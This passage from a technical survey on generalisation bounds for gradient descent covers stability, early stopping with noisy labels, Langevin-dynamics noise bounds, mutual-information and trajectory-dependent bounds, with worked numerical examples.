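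These lower bounds are for the worst-case problem, and extra epochs help on many others. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) shows that in linear regression, when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, one pass can be arbitrarily far from the best possible error, while many epochs reach it. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) finds that for some problems where the labels depend on a hidden direction of the input, SGD can learn that direction from a number of examples proportional to the dimension if it reuses examples, but not if it uses each one only once.

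Linear classification of separable data is the clearest case of harmless long training. Suppose some linear classifier gets every example right by a margin of at least s, and the inputs have length at most 1. Schliserman and Koren (2022), in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, use the fact that the gradient of the logistic loss is never longer than the loss itself. Put into the twin-run recursion, this gives an average divergence of at most

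(2α/n) Σ_t E R_S(w_t).

The training loss now multiplies every step size, so late steps hardly count. Because a classifier of length about log(T)/s brings every loss below 1/T, the sum α Σ_t R_S(w_t) is of order log²T/s². The resulting test loss is of order

log²T/(s²T) + log²T/(s²n).

With s = 0.5 and n = 60,000, the second term, ignoring constants, is 0.008 after 60,000 steps and 0.021 after 60 million.

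If the loss falls only like 1/u as the margin u of a prediction grows, the bound becomes T^{−1/3} + T^{2/3}/n, again leaving out constants and the dependence on s. It is lowest at T = n and useless by T = n^{1.5}, so early stopping helps. Schliserman and Koren (2023), in *Tight Risk Bounds for Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved nearly matching lower bounds, so the risk itself can rise this way. Even the logistic loss eventually overfits, but only once log T is of order s√n, which means T around 10^53 in the example above. The classification error need not rise even then, because the direction of the parameters converges to the classifier with the largest margin, as Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018.

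Separable data contain no contradictory labels, but long training can be harmless with noisy labels too. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, study the shortest parameters that fit noisy data exactly, which gradient descent from the origin reaches if it runs for long enough. Suppose the inputs vary strongly in k directions and weakly, by equal amounts, in N others, with N much larger than n. Fitting noise of variance σ² then adds about

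σ²(k/n + n/N)

to the test loss, up to constants. For k = 10, n = 60,000 and N = 100 million, that is less than a thousandth of σ². The model spreads the noise over so many weak directions that it hardly affects new predictions. The total variance of the inputs must also be small compared with n times the largest variance, or the model fails to learn the signal.

A stability bound cannot help in this case, as the split of the excess risk shows. The trained model has zero training loss and a test loss of about σ², so its generalisation gap is about σ², and no valid bound on the gap can be smaller. The other part of the split is −σ² on average, because w* has an average training loss of σ², so the two parts cancel. Replacing the second part with the optimisation error, which is never negative, removes this cancellation and leaves a bound on the excess risk of at least about σ².

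Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found in *Deep Double Descent* that the test error of a large network can fall, rise as the network starts to fit its training set, and then fall again with further training. The rise was most pronounced when some labels were wrong. Medium-sized networks that could only just fit the data did better when stopped early. In *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) traced the double descent to parts of a network that learn at different speeds, each with its own best stopping time. Adjusting the step sizes of the layers so that these times coincided removed the second descent and improved the early-stopped network. The best stopping time therefore depends partly on how the total step size is shared among the layers. A stability bound that only increases with T cannot reproduce the second fall in test error.

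### Stopping before the network fits wrong labels

Early stopping is most useful when a network learns the correct labels before the wrong ones. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2020) proves that this happens for a wide network with one hidden layer when the inputs form tight clusters and only a limited fraction of the labels in each cluster is wrong. In the first iterations of gradient descent, the network fits the correct labels and essentially ignores the wrong ones. Fitting the wrong labels requires the parameters to move much further from their starting point, which takes many more iterations.

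A linear model trained on ten nearly identical images shows the mechanism. The inner product is 0.99 between different images and 1 between each image and itself. Eight images have the correct label 1 and two have the wrong label −1, so the average label is 0.6. Gradient descent on the squared loss learns each pattern of labels at a rate proportional to an eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products. The eigenvalue is 9.91 for the average label and 0.01 for the differences between labels, so the model learns the average 991 times faster. If training stops after the model has learned the average but before it has learned the differences, the model correctly predicts a positive label for all ten images. Changing one more label from 1 to −1 lowers the average only to 0.4, so no prediction changes sign.

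An image with no near copies has an eigenvalue of 1, so the model learns its label, right or wrong, about a hundred times faster than the wrong labels in the cluster. Changing that label still changes the prediction for the image after early stopping, so early stopping does not make uniform stability small. It can make stability small on average if there are few such images. The theorem excludes them by assuming that every cluster has many examples, whereas Feldman's long-tail argument depends on the data containing many rare examples.

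Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-Stopped Neural Networks Are Consistent*, drop the cluster assumption and allow a general distribution with noisy labels. They show that gradient descent with early stopping on a wide, shallow ReLU network gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible logistic loss and classification error, given enough data and width. The network's predicted probabilities also approach the true ones. They do not show that early stopping is necessary in general, but they prove that, with a single input variable, classifiers that interpolate in a certain local sense never reach the lowest possible error, no matter how much data they have. Benign overfitting in linear regression also needs many more directions than examples.

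*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a risk bound for deep networks with smooth activations, in which some terms fall as αT grows and others rise. The proof shows that SGD on the network stays close to SGD on a linear model with fixed features. For a network of width m, the squared difference between the two is of order (αT)⁵/m, up to logarithms and a factor that grows exponentially with depth. With a total step size of 173, the best value for the convex example with 60,000 images, the width would have to exceed 150 billion units to make this difference small.

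## Bounds for training with added noise

Most of the proofs so far bound ε by showing that twin runs end close together. Uniform stability only requires their expected losses to be close. Suppose each run is equally likely to end in the left or right valley of the loss. The expected losses then agree, even if a particular pair of runs ends in opposite valleys. It is therefore enough for the probability distributions of the final parameters to be close. For a loss between 0 and 1, ε is at most the total variation distance between these distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of parameters.

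When plain SGD is run on two datasets that differ in one example, the distributions of its outputs overlap poorly. From a fixed starting point, one step leads to one of n points, and a run that has used the differing example generally reaches a point that the other run cannot. The total variation distance is then the probability of having used that example, which is about 0.63 after one epoch of sampling with replacement. Adding smooth noise to each step spreads the probability around these points, so the two distributions overlap more.

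Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds such noise at every step:

w_{t+1} = w_t − α_t ∇f(w_t; z_{i_t}) + √(2α_tτ) ξ_t.

Here ξ_t is a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, one for each parameter, and the temperature τ sets the noise level. Many papers use the inverse temperature, 1/τ, instead. As the step size goes to zero, SGLD with full-batch gradients approaches a continuous-time process called Langevin dynamics.

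### One Gaussian step

Suppose both runs are at the same parameters w and use full-batch gradients, which differ by at most 2L/n. After one noisy step, each run has a Gaussian distribution with variance 2ατ in every direction, and the two centres are at most 2αL/n apart. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two distributions are by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of their densities. For two Gaussians of equal variance it is the squared distance between the centres divided by twice the variance, so

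KL ≤ (2αL/n)² / (4ατ) = αL²/(τn²).

Li, Luo and Qiao (2019), in *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning*, add up these contributions over the whole run. The sum is valid because the KL divergence between two random paths is the sum of the divergences of their steps, each computed for runs with the same history. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2), which gives

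ε ≤ (L/n) √( Σ_t α_t / (2τ) ).

The new bound does not depend on the smoothness constant β. With L = 1, β = 10, α = 0.1 and n = 60,000, the plain recursion passes 1 at the 19th step. With noise at τ = 0.00001, the new bound is 0.037 after 1,000 steps and reaches 1 only after 720,000 steps.

The hilltop model shows why curvature drops out of the bound: a hilltop pushes the two runs apart exponentially but spreads the noise at the same rate. Suppose the curvature is −1, α = 0.1, τ = 0.000001, there are n = 60,000 examples, and the differing example changes the average gradient by 2/n. The centres of the two distributions then stay within 3.5% of a standard deviation of each other, however long the runs last, and the total variation distance stays below 0.014.

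### From full batches to single examples

SGLD usually takes one random example per step. A step on the differing example can then move the centres 2αL apart instead of 2αL/n, but it happens only once in n steps on average. A simple average over these cases gives a bound that shrinks like 1/√n. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, recover the rate 1/n by counting how much the noise in the other steps restores the overlap. They measure overlap with the Hellinger distance, a relative of the KL divergence, and obtain

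ε = O( (1/n) ( k_0 + L √( Σ_{t>k_0} α_t/τ ) ) ).

Here k_0 is the number of steps before the step size first falls below τ/L². During these steps the noise is too weak for the overlap argument, so the proof uses the burn-in argument instead, which adds at most k_0/n to the bound.

The SGLD bound grows like the square root of Σα_t. The bounds for noiseless SGD grow faster, in proportion to Σα_t in the convex case and exponentially in Σα_t in the worst case. The SGLD bound also allows constant step sizes and has no explicit dependence on dimension.

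However, the bound needs a lot of noise to be useful. If a constant step size exceeds τ/L², every step counts towards k_0, and the bound is T/n, which is vacuous after one epoch. If the step size is below τ/L², the noise added in one step has length about √(2ατd), where d is the number of parameters. That is at least √(2d) times the longest possible gradient step. For the MNIST network with 18,000 parameters, √(2d) is about 190.

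Li and colleagues show that if the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation at least 14 times the length of the longest gradient step, the expected gap after T steps on n examples is at most 0.41√T/n. After 100 epochs on 60,000 examples, this is 0.017. Lowering the factor from 14 to 1.4 raises the constant from 0.41 to 42 and the bound to 1.7. If the gradient always points the same way, the movement it causes eventually exceeds the accumulated noise, which grows only like √t. With noise 14 times the gradient step, this takes about 200 steps. But the noise also pushes the parameters along every other direction in which the loss is curved.

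Full-batch training has no such condition on the step size. Let S be the total step size. If nothing pulls the parameters back, the noise adds up to a standard deviation of √(2τS) in each parameter, and the full-batch bound equals ε when this is

LS/(nε).

On a flat loss, the differing example can shift the parameters by at most 2LS/n. For ε = 0.05, the noise in every direction must be ten times this bound. With L = 1, S = 100 and n = 60,000, the required noise is 0.033 per parameter, about the size of the initial weights in a layer 1,000 units wide. With L = 78.72, the value Kuzborskij and Lampert measured, it is 2.6.

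Li and colleagues got a non-vacuous bound for noisy full-batch training on all 60,000 MNIST images by using measured gradient lengths in place of L. Convergence was slow, and they stopped at 90% training accuracy. They tested random labels on only 10,000 images, because fitting those labels was quite slow with enough noise to tighten the bound.

### Noise with a pull towards the origin

The bounds above still grow with T. To stop the growth, the runs have to forget the differing example. Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, assume that the loss is dissipative, which means that for some m > 0 and b ≥ 0

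⟨w, ∇f(w; z)⟩ ≥ m‖w‖² − b

for all w and z. At distances beyond √(b/m), the gradient always pulls the parameters back towards the origin. Closer in, the loss can have any number of hills and valleys. Weight decay is enough to satisfy the condition: an L-Lipschitz loss plus the penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² has m = μ/2 and b = L²/(2μ). The pull then starts at distance L/μ, which is 2,000 for L = 1 and μ = 0.0005.

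A proof can make the noise in one twin run the mirror image of the noise in the other. While the runs use the same examples, the mirrored noise makes the distance between them rise and fall at random. The pull stops this distance from growing without limit, so it eventually reaches zero. The proof then gives both runs identical noise, and they stay together until one of them meets the differing example.

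Langevin dynamics also approaches a limiting distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−R_S(w)/τ), with the weight decay penalty included in R_S. This Gibbs distribution is stable. If the loss without the penalty lies between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes R_S(w) by at most 1/n for every w, so the density changes by a factor of at most e^{2/(nτ)}, which is close to 1 when τ is much larger than 1/n. Raginsky and colleagues prove stability without assuming a bounded loss and show that SGLD gets close to this limit. But their estimate of the difference between SGLD and the continuous process grows with the sum of the step sizes, so they must fix the training time before choosing a small enough step.

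Farghly and Rebeschini (2021), in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, removed this growth. With batches of B examples, a batch misses the differing example with probability 1 − B/n. In that case, the distance between the two distributions shrinks by a factor e^{−α/C}, where C plays the role of a forgetting time. Otherwise it grows by at most 2αL. For the continuous version of SGLD, the distance therefore never exceeds about

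2LCB/(n − B).

The argument has the same form as in the strongly convex theorem, with C in place of 1/γ. If B = n, every step uses the differing example, so no steps are left to reduce its effect, and the bound grows indefinitely.

For steps of finite size, their bound contains an extra term of order √(αd), where α is the step size. To make this term as small as 1/n, they choose α of order 1/(n²d). With constants equal to 1, this gives α = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the MNIST network, and the step sizes would take about a billion epochs to add up to 1.

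The noise need not be Gaussian. Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, allow any independent noise with finite variance and a continuous density that is positive everywhere. They bound the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance between the runs over all ways of pairing them, and their bound is proportional to B/n at any training time. They use a pairwise form of dissipativity:

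⟨∇f(u; z) − ∇f(v; z), u − v⟩ ≥ m‖u − v‖² − K.

They also prove a bound for SGD without added noise that does not grow with T, but it contains a term 2K/m that does not shrink with more data. If the loss on some example has two minima a distance D apart, both gradients are zero there, so K is at least mD². The bound on the distance between the runs is then at least √2·D in the long run, more than the distance between the minima. The term reflects a real obstacle, because noiseless runs near different minima may never meet.

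### The price of forgetting

For two runs in different valleys to meet, one must cross the ridge between them. With Gaussian noise, this takes time of order e^{H/τ}, where H is the height of the ridge. If H = 0.1 and τ = 0.001, that is e^{100}. Raginsky and colleagues note that this exponential dependence on 1/τ is unavoidable when the loss has several minima. Their general estimate is also exponential in the number of parameters, d. With τ = 1/log n, they get an excess risk that falls only as 1/log n, after a number of steps that can be exponential in d.

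The forgetting time of Farghly and Rebeschini doesn't depend on d in the weight decay setting, but for μ < β it contains the factor

exp( 2L²(β − μ)/(τμ²) ).

With L = 1, β = 10 and μ = 0.0005, the exponent falls to 1 only when the temperature τ reaches 80 million. At τ = 1/60,000, it is 4.8 trillion. The exponential disappears if μ is at least β, but weight decay that strong makes the whole objective convex.

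For continuous Langevin dynamics with weight decay and a loss between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues prove

expected gap ≤ (2L e^{4/τ}/n) · 1/√(τμ)

at any time. For L = 1, μ = 0.0005 and n = 60,000, this is 0.08 at τ = 1 but vacuous below τ ≈ 0.64. At τ = 0.64, the Gibbs distribution makes parameters with zero loss only about five times as likely as equally long ones with the largest possible loss, so training has hardly any effect. In *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*, Futami and Fujisawa (2023) no longer need step sizes that shrink with n, but the continuous-time form of their bound still contains e^{8/τ}.

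### A bound that does not wait for forgetting

In 2025 a different argument removed the exponential. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, compare the trained parameters with the random initial ones instead of comparing twin runs. They study continuous Langevin dynamics with weight decay matched to the initialisation, so that without data the initial distribution would never change. Let q_0 be this distribution, q_t the distribution at time t and q_∞ the Gibbs limit, whose density is that of q_0 times e^{−R_S/τ}, up to a constant. (R_S here excludes the weight decay.)

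A general fact about such processes, related to the second law of thermodynamics, is that KL(q_t‖q_∞) never increases. Writing out both divergences and cancelling the constant gives

KL(q_t‖q_0) ≤ ( E R_S(w_0) − E R_S(w_t) ) / τ.

Training can therefore move the distribution away from its start only as far as the fall in training loss, divided by the temperature, allows. A standard result from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the gap of a random model by its KL divergence from a distribution fixed in advance, then gives, with probability at least 1 − p over training sets,

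expected gap in error ≤ √( ( E R_S(w_0)/τ + ln(1/p) ) / (2n) ).

The bound holds at every time, even when the process is far from its limit, and doesn't depend on the dimension, gradient length or smoothness constant. The next table gives its values for 60,000 examples with two classes, an initial loss of 0.7 and 99% confidence. The third column follows because the bound also covers random labels, on which the test error is 50%. The fourth is based on the fact that, near a minimum, noise eventually adds about τ/2 to the training loss for each curved direction, however strong the curvature.

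| Temperature | Bound on the gap | Lowest training error on random labels | Loss added by 1,000 curved directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 0.59 | no limit | 0.008 |
| 10/n | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 100/n | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.83 |

A useful bound therefore requires enough noise to prevent the network from fitting random labels, and that noise also prevents it from memorising rare examples. At τ = 10/n, with a loss between 0 and 1, changing one label changes any probability under the Gibbs distribution by a factor of at most e^{0.2}. Changing a training image's label from "truck" to "cat" can thus raise the probability that the model calls that image "cat" by at most 22%. If Feldman's long-tail argument is right, this limit on memorisation lowers accuracy on data with many rare subpopulations.

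Harel and colleagues find that in linear regression with d parameters, noise does little harm when 1/τ is much larger than d and much smaller than n. An overparameterised model has no such range if fitting most of its examples requires a separate direction in parameter space for each. For 60,000 perpendicular inputs and negligible weight decay, the noise at τ = 1/n adds ½ to the squared loss, which equals the loss from predicting 0 for labels of 1 and −1.

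Results on real data are better. Harel and colleagues trained overparameterised networks on small two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and on a parity problem, and the training error plus the bound was below 0.5. Unlike most non-vacuous bounds, this one can be computed before training. It is not very tight, and they stress that more noise narrows the gap between training and test error without necessarily lowering the test error.

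### SGD's own noise

SGD's own sampling noise can be too weak to serve as the noise that these theorems need. The gradient on one example equals the average gradient plus a deviation that averages to zero. If the deviations have length 1 and spread evenly over a million parameters, then at α = 0.1 they match an SGLD temperature of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is more than 300 times below 1/n for 60,000 examples.

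But the deviations of n examples' gradients from their mean span fewer than n directions, so in an overparameterised network SGD adds no noise in most directions at any given step. Farghly and Rebeschini remark that their theorem also covers Gaussian noise that is zero in some directions, but this cannot hold in general, because if two valleys lie along a noise-free direction, runs in different valleys may never meet. SGD's noise also disappears once the network fits every example. It takes only finitely many values at each step, so the KL divergence between twin runs can be infinite.

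Mou and colleagues note that their results do not carry over directly to models of SGD whose noise depends on the data. Ma and colleagues also consider the SGLD theory hard to extend to SGD. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) applies an SGLD bound to image-generating models but uses a heuristic for SGD and Adam, a variant with adaptive step sizes, because neither adds Gaussian noise. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (May 2026) still described the information terms in such bounds as essentially intractable for SGD and Adam on deep networks.

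Some models replace Gaussian noise with heavy-tailed noise, which occasionally makes very large jumps and can have infinite variance. Training can then cross a ridge in a single jump, so the crossing time depends on the ridge's width and grows only like a power of 1/noise, not exponentially. Zhu and colleagues report that Raj and co-authors proved time-uniform bounds for heavy-tailed noise in 2023, for quadratic losses and a class of non-convex ones. But these bounds, too, assume noise added to the gradient steps, and SGD near interpolation makes no large jumps.

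## Bounds that follow the training path

The noise bounds in the previous section contain L mostly because their proofs replace the length of every gradient with this worst-case value. A trajectory-dependent bound uses the gradients that occur during training.

### Squared gradient lengths

Li and colleagues took this step for noisy full-batch gradient descent. Let s_t be the standard deviation of the noise that step t adds to each parameter. Li and colleagues compare a run on S with a run in which a blank example, whose loss is always zero, takes the place of z_i. From the same parameters w, the two updates differ by α_t∇f(w; z_i)/n, which adds

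α_t² ‖∇f(w; z_i)‖² / (2 s_t² n²)

to the KL divergence between the runs. Adding up the steps and averaging over the examples gives, for a loss between 0 and 1,

expected gap ≤ (2/n) √( Σ_t (α_t²/s_t²) E G_t ),

where G_t is the average squared length of the n training gradients at step t. Apart from the factor of 2, this is the earlier full-batch bound with G_t in place of L².

Unlike L, G_t depends on the labels. A network learning true labels soon fits most examples, and their gradients shrink. With random labels, the gradients stay large until the network has memorised the examples one by one. The main experiment trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units on 10,000 MNIST images, with the noise always 0.2 times the step size. The ratio α_t/s_t is therefore 5 at every step, and the bound is 0.001 √(Σ_t G_t), which reaches 1 when the squared gradient lengths add up to a million.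 As the share of random labels grew, both the measured gap and the bound rose, and their curves had similar shapes. With true labels, the gradients became much smaller late in training, so further steps added little to the bound.

A non-vacuous bound for random labels is very hard to obtain. Li and colleagues point out that with ten classes the true gap is 0.9, so a bound that is loose by a factor of 2 already exceeds 1. With true labels, a looser bound can still be non-vacuous, as their MNIST bound from the previous section is. The mini-batch version has a constant about 2.9 times larger and requires much stronger noise. Its values exceeded 1 in the main mini-batch experiments, which also used larger steps than the theorem allows. A further run, with clipped gradients and enough noise to satisfy the theorem, still gave a larger bound for random labels than for true ones.

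### Forecasting the next step

A gradient can be large even when it depends little on any one training example. If all examples push the parameters the same way, replacing one changes the gradient very little. Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019) use this fact in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* to remove the common part of the gradient from their bound.

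Suppose an analyst knows every training example except one, and also knows which examples go into each batch. The analyst can forecast each noisy step by using the average gradient of the known examples in place of the missing one. The forecast is exact whenever the batch does not contain the missing example. When it does, the forecast is off by α_tξ_t, where for batches of b examples

ξ_t = (1/b) (gradient on the missing example − average gradient on the others).

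For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is then at most a constant times E √( Σ_t α_t²‖ξ_t‖²/s_t² ), where the expectation includes the choice of the missing example. In small-batch training, most terms of the sum are zero because the missing example appears only once per epoch.

In the experiments of Negrea and colleagues, the sum of ‖ξ_t‖² was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the sum of squared gradient lengths. Because the sum is under a square root, using ‖ξ_t‖² instead makes a bound of the same form 10 to 100 times smaller. Their estimates stayed non-vacuous for many more epochs than an earlier bound by Mou and colleagues that uses gradient lengths. However, the new bound was tightest with small steps and strong noise, and Negrea and colleagues acknowledge that very low training error is hard to reach under those conditions.

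### Mutual information

These bounds belong to a family that measures how much the trained parameters reveal about the training set. The mutual information I(W; S) compares two distributions of the parameters W, one for a given training set S and one averaged over all training sets. It is the KL divergence between them, averaged over S. It is zero if the algorithm ignores its data. Xu and Raginsky proved in 2017 that, for a loss between 0 and 1,

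|expected gap| ≤ √( I(W; S) / (2n) ),

with information measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For 60,000 examples, a bound of 0.05 allows all the parameters together to carry 300 nats, or about 430 bits. A network that has memorised random labels in ten classes carries at least ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats per example, which makes the bound at least 1.07.

The formula is usually useless for plain SGD. Without added noise, the final parameters can identify the training set exactly, and the mutual information can be infinite if the inputs vary continuously.

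### Noise that exists only in the proof

Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found a way to apply the formula without changing the algorithm. SGD runs as usual and produces w_1, …, w_T. The proof defines a second, imaginary run that makes the same updates and adds Gaussian noise ε_t of standard deviation s_t:

w̃_{t+1} = w̃_t − α_t ∇f(w_t; B_t) + ε_t,

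where B_t is the batch and the gradient is its average. The important detail is that the gradient comes from the real parameters w_t and not from w̃_t. The imaginary run therefore ends at w_T plus the accumulated noise ξ, however curved the loss is. Then

gap(w_T) = gap(w_T + ξ) + (rise in training loss from adding ξ) − (rise in test loss from adding ξ).

The mutual information formula bounds gap(w_T + ξ). For a loss between 0 and 1, the theorem is

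|expected gap| ≤ √( (1/n) Σ_t (α_t²/s_t²) E[V_t + Γ_t] ) + |E[rise in training loss − rise in test loss]|.

V_t is the squared distance between the batch gradient and the gradient of the test loss at w_t. Γ_t is the squared change in the gradient of the test loss when the noise accumulated so far perturbs w_t. An update that would be the same for any training set carries no information about the one used, so only deviations from the test gradient increase the bound.

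V_t is a true variance only during the first epoch, because after that w_t depends on the examples in the batch. When a network fits its training set exactly, the batch gradient is zero and V_t equals the squared length of the test gradient, which can be large even though the weights have stopped changing. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) therefore treats V_t as a deviation that may include bias, and as a variance only under extra conditions.

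Because the noise is imaginary, the bound holds for every choice of s_1, …, s_T, provided the choice does not depend on the run. More noise hides the updates better and shrinks the part that comes from mutual information, but it moves the parameters further from w_T. If w_T lies in a flat region, where the loss hardly changes nearby, the proof can use a lot of noise at little cost. For s_t = s at every step, the training loss rises by about

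(s²T/2) · tr H,

where tr H is the sum of the loss curvatures at w_T over all directions.

Because the noise accumulates, Γ_t can grow like β²s²d·t for a β-smooth loss, where d is the number of parameters. Neu and colleagues found that, with this growth, their analysis gives no bound that shrinks with n for one epoch of small-batch SGD with the textbook step size of order 1/√n. Step sizes of order 1/n give a bound of order n^{−1/3}, but they add up to only a constant over the epoch, and the rate hides a dependence on d.

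### Which measured quantities follow the gap

Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, removed Γ_t by comparing each batch gradient with a single average over runs and examples. V_t below refers to this version, which they call gradient dispersion. Assuming that noise does not lower the test loss, they optimise s and get, for a loss between 0 and 1,

expected gap ≤ 1.5 · ( (T/(4n)) · Σ_t α_t² E V_t · E tr H )^{1/3}.

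With 60,000 examples, batches of 128, α = 0.1, V_t = 0.01 and tr H = 10, the bound is 0.68 after ten epochs and 3.1 after a hundred. Doubling the data at a fixed number of epochs leaves T/n unchanged but doubles the number of terms in the sum, so the bound rises by 26% unless V_t falls. Doubling the batch size halves both T and V_t, which halves the bound.

Wang and Mao estimated the bound for a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, varying the width and the proportion of random labels. The estimate rose and fell with the measured gap in every case. It decreased with width, whereas a parameter count would increase. They show these trends on a logarithmic scale, and their argument relies on the trends rather than on the bound being below 1.

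The bound gets the trend wrong for batch size. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found it numerically loose. Smaller batches gave a smaller generalisation gap but, as the formula predicts, a larger bound. The curvature part followed the measured gap to some extent, but the sum over V_t moved in the opposite direction. Neu and colleagues had already noted that their bound favours large batches, although these often do not do better in practice.

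### Convex problems where these bounds fail

Information about the training set does not always harm generalisation. In the earlier model with one parameter for each of N perpendicular inputs and the loss 1 − ⟨x, w⟩, one epoch of SGD with α = 0.004 gives a gap of 0.004 and a stability bound of 0.008. The parameters that have moved identify exactly which inputs were in the training set. If N is at least n², this is at least n ln n nats of information, and the mutual information bound is at least 2.3 for n = 60,000 examples.

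Proof-only noise repairs this example because adding noise with mean zero does not change a linear loss on average, but it does not work for every convex problem. According to Peng and colleagues' summary, Haghifam and co-authors showed in 2023 that there are convex Lipschitz losses on a bounded region for which a range of information-theoretic bounds on gradient descent, including versions with Gaussian noise, stay above a constant however large n is. Uniform stability gives the best possible rate, 1/√n, on the same problems. In 2024 Attias and co-authors found that on some such problems every accurate learner, not just gradient descent, must carry a lot of information about its training examples, as measured by a conditional form of mutual information.

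Peng and colleagues responded by changing the imaginary run. Before adding noise, their proof shifts the final parameters by a displacement that may depend on the whole training history. A shift towards the average result of many runs removes information, and it otherwise adds little to the bound if it follows flat directions of the loss. The bound then has one term for the information that remains after the shift and another for how the shift and the noise change the gap between training and test loss.

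For convex problems, the displacement for example i moves w_T to its average over all possible values of z_i, with the other examples fixed. The shifted parameters carry no information about z_i, so the mutual information is zero. What remains is at most

(2L/n) Σ_i E‖w_T − E[w_T | the other examples]‖,

which is a form of on-average stability. For gradient descent with T steps of size α, this is at most 8L²α√T + 8L²αT/n. Up to a constant, this is the known stability bound for losses with kinks. The theorem does not overturn the 2023 result, which concerns bounds without such a displacement. A further theorem, for accurate learners in general, requires the optimisation error to vanish, and Peng and colleagues call it partial and preliminary.

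Bounds that follow the training path appear much tighter for neural networks than earlier bounds. One experiment used six ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 for each setting and capped the loss when evaluating the bound. The bound was only a few per cent above the measured generalisation gap, and it tracked the gap as the batch size, step size, share of wrong labels and weight decay changed.

Much of this accuracy has a simple explanation. Suppose the displacement takes every run to its starting point plus the average movement of all runs. The shifted parameters don't depend on the training set, so their expected training loss equals their expected test loss. By the decomposition above, the remaining penalty for the shift is then exactly the gap we wanted to bound. The setting in the main figure puts a weight of 10⁹ on removing information, which is close to this extreme, and the penalty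 makes up nearly the whole bound. Peng and colleagues estimate the penalty from gradients and curvatures on held-out data. They call this reliance on held-out data the major limitation and say that it prevents the bound from certifying a training run.

### Weight norms and kernels along the path

*Generalization Error Bounds for Deep Neural Networks Trained by SGD* (Wang and Ma, 2022) tracks the size of the weights instead of the information in them. Classical theory bounds the Rademacher complexity of a ReLU network by the product of its layers' norms, divided by √n. Those norms are known only after training, so the paper bounds them using the training loss.

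Multiplying the weights of one layer by r multiplies the output by r, so the inner product of a layer's weights with the gradient of the output is the output itself. For the squared loss ½(Φ − y)², labels between −1 and 1 and very small steps, the squared norm of every layer therefore grows at a rate of at most

2√(2R_S) (1 − √(2R_S)).

Multiplying by the step sizes and adding up gives the cumulative loss, CL. The norms stop growing once the training loss reaches zero. For K layers whose squared norms start at about κ², the gap is, up to constants and a small confidence term, at most

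(κ² + CL)^{K/2} / √n.

The theorem needs no Lipschitz constant or smoothness constant β, so it allows kinks. But it assumes that the network's output is bounded and that the step sizes eventually decay faster than t^{−K/(K+1)}. For SGD, Wang and Ma control the norms only on average, so a bound that holds with 95% confidence is larger by a factor of 20^{K/2}, or 400 for four layers.

They report non-vacuous bounds for a three-input regression problem and for telling zeros from ones in MNIST. They also measured CL for the 16-layer network VGG-16 on two classes of CIFAR-10. CL was 6.6 with the true labels, 21.2 with 20% label noise and 50.6 with 80%, so it distinguishes simple from noisy data. But the bound depends on the eighth power of CL. Even with κ² = 0, 6.6⁸ is 3.6 million, and dividing by √n for 10,000 images gives 36,000. The starting norm also matters. The theorem treats κ² as a constant,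 but a standard initialisation gives a hidden layer of 512 units a squared norm of about 1,000.

Path-kernel bounds start from an exact formula for training with very small steps. Let time t be the sum of the step sizes so far, and let

K(z, z′) = ∫ ⟨∇f(w_t; z), ∇f(w_t; z′)⟩ dt

over the whole run. This path kernel is large if the gradients on z and z′ pointed the same way for most of training. The final loss on any example z is its initial loss minus (1/n) Σ_i K(z, z_i), so the trained network is a kernel machine, a model that makes predictions by weighing similarities to the training examples.

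If K were fixed before training, standard kernel theory would give, for a loss between 0 and 1,

expected gap ≤ 2 √( (1/n) ∫ E G_t dt ),

with the same average squared gradient lengths as in the bound of Li and colleagues. For G_t = 1, a total step size of 100 and 60,000 examples, that is 0.08. But K comes from the path, and the path depends on the training set, so a valid bound must cover every kernel that some training set could produce. This is manageable for very wide networks near their starting point, where the gradients hardly change during training. For networks that learn features, the range of possible kernels can be large enough to make the bound vacuous again.

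### What a finished run can predict

All these bounds need quantities from training, and some need the gradient of the test loss, which requires held-out data. But 10,000 held-out examples are enough to estimate the error directly to within 1.5 percentage points at 99% confidence, so a path bound of 0.3 adds nothing. Most of the bounds are also about an average over training sets, so measurements from one run only estimate the quantity in the theorem. The temperature bound of Harel and colleagues avoids both problems because it does not depend on the run.

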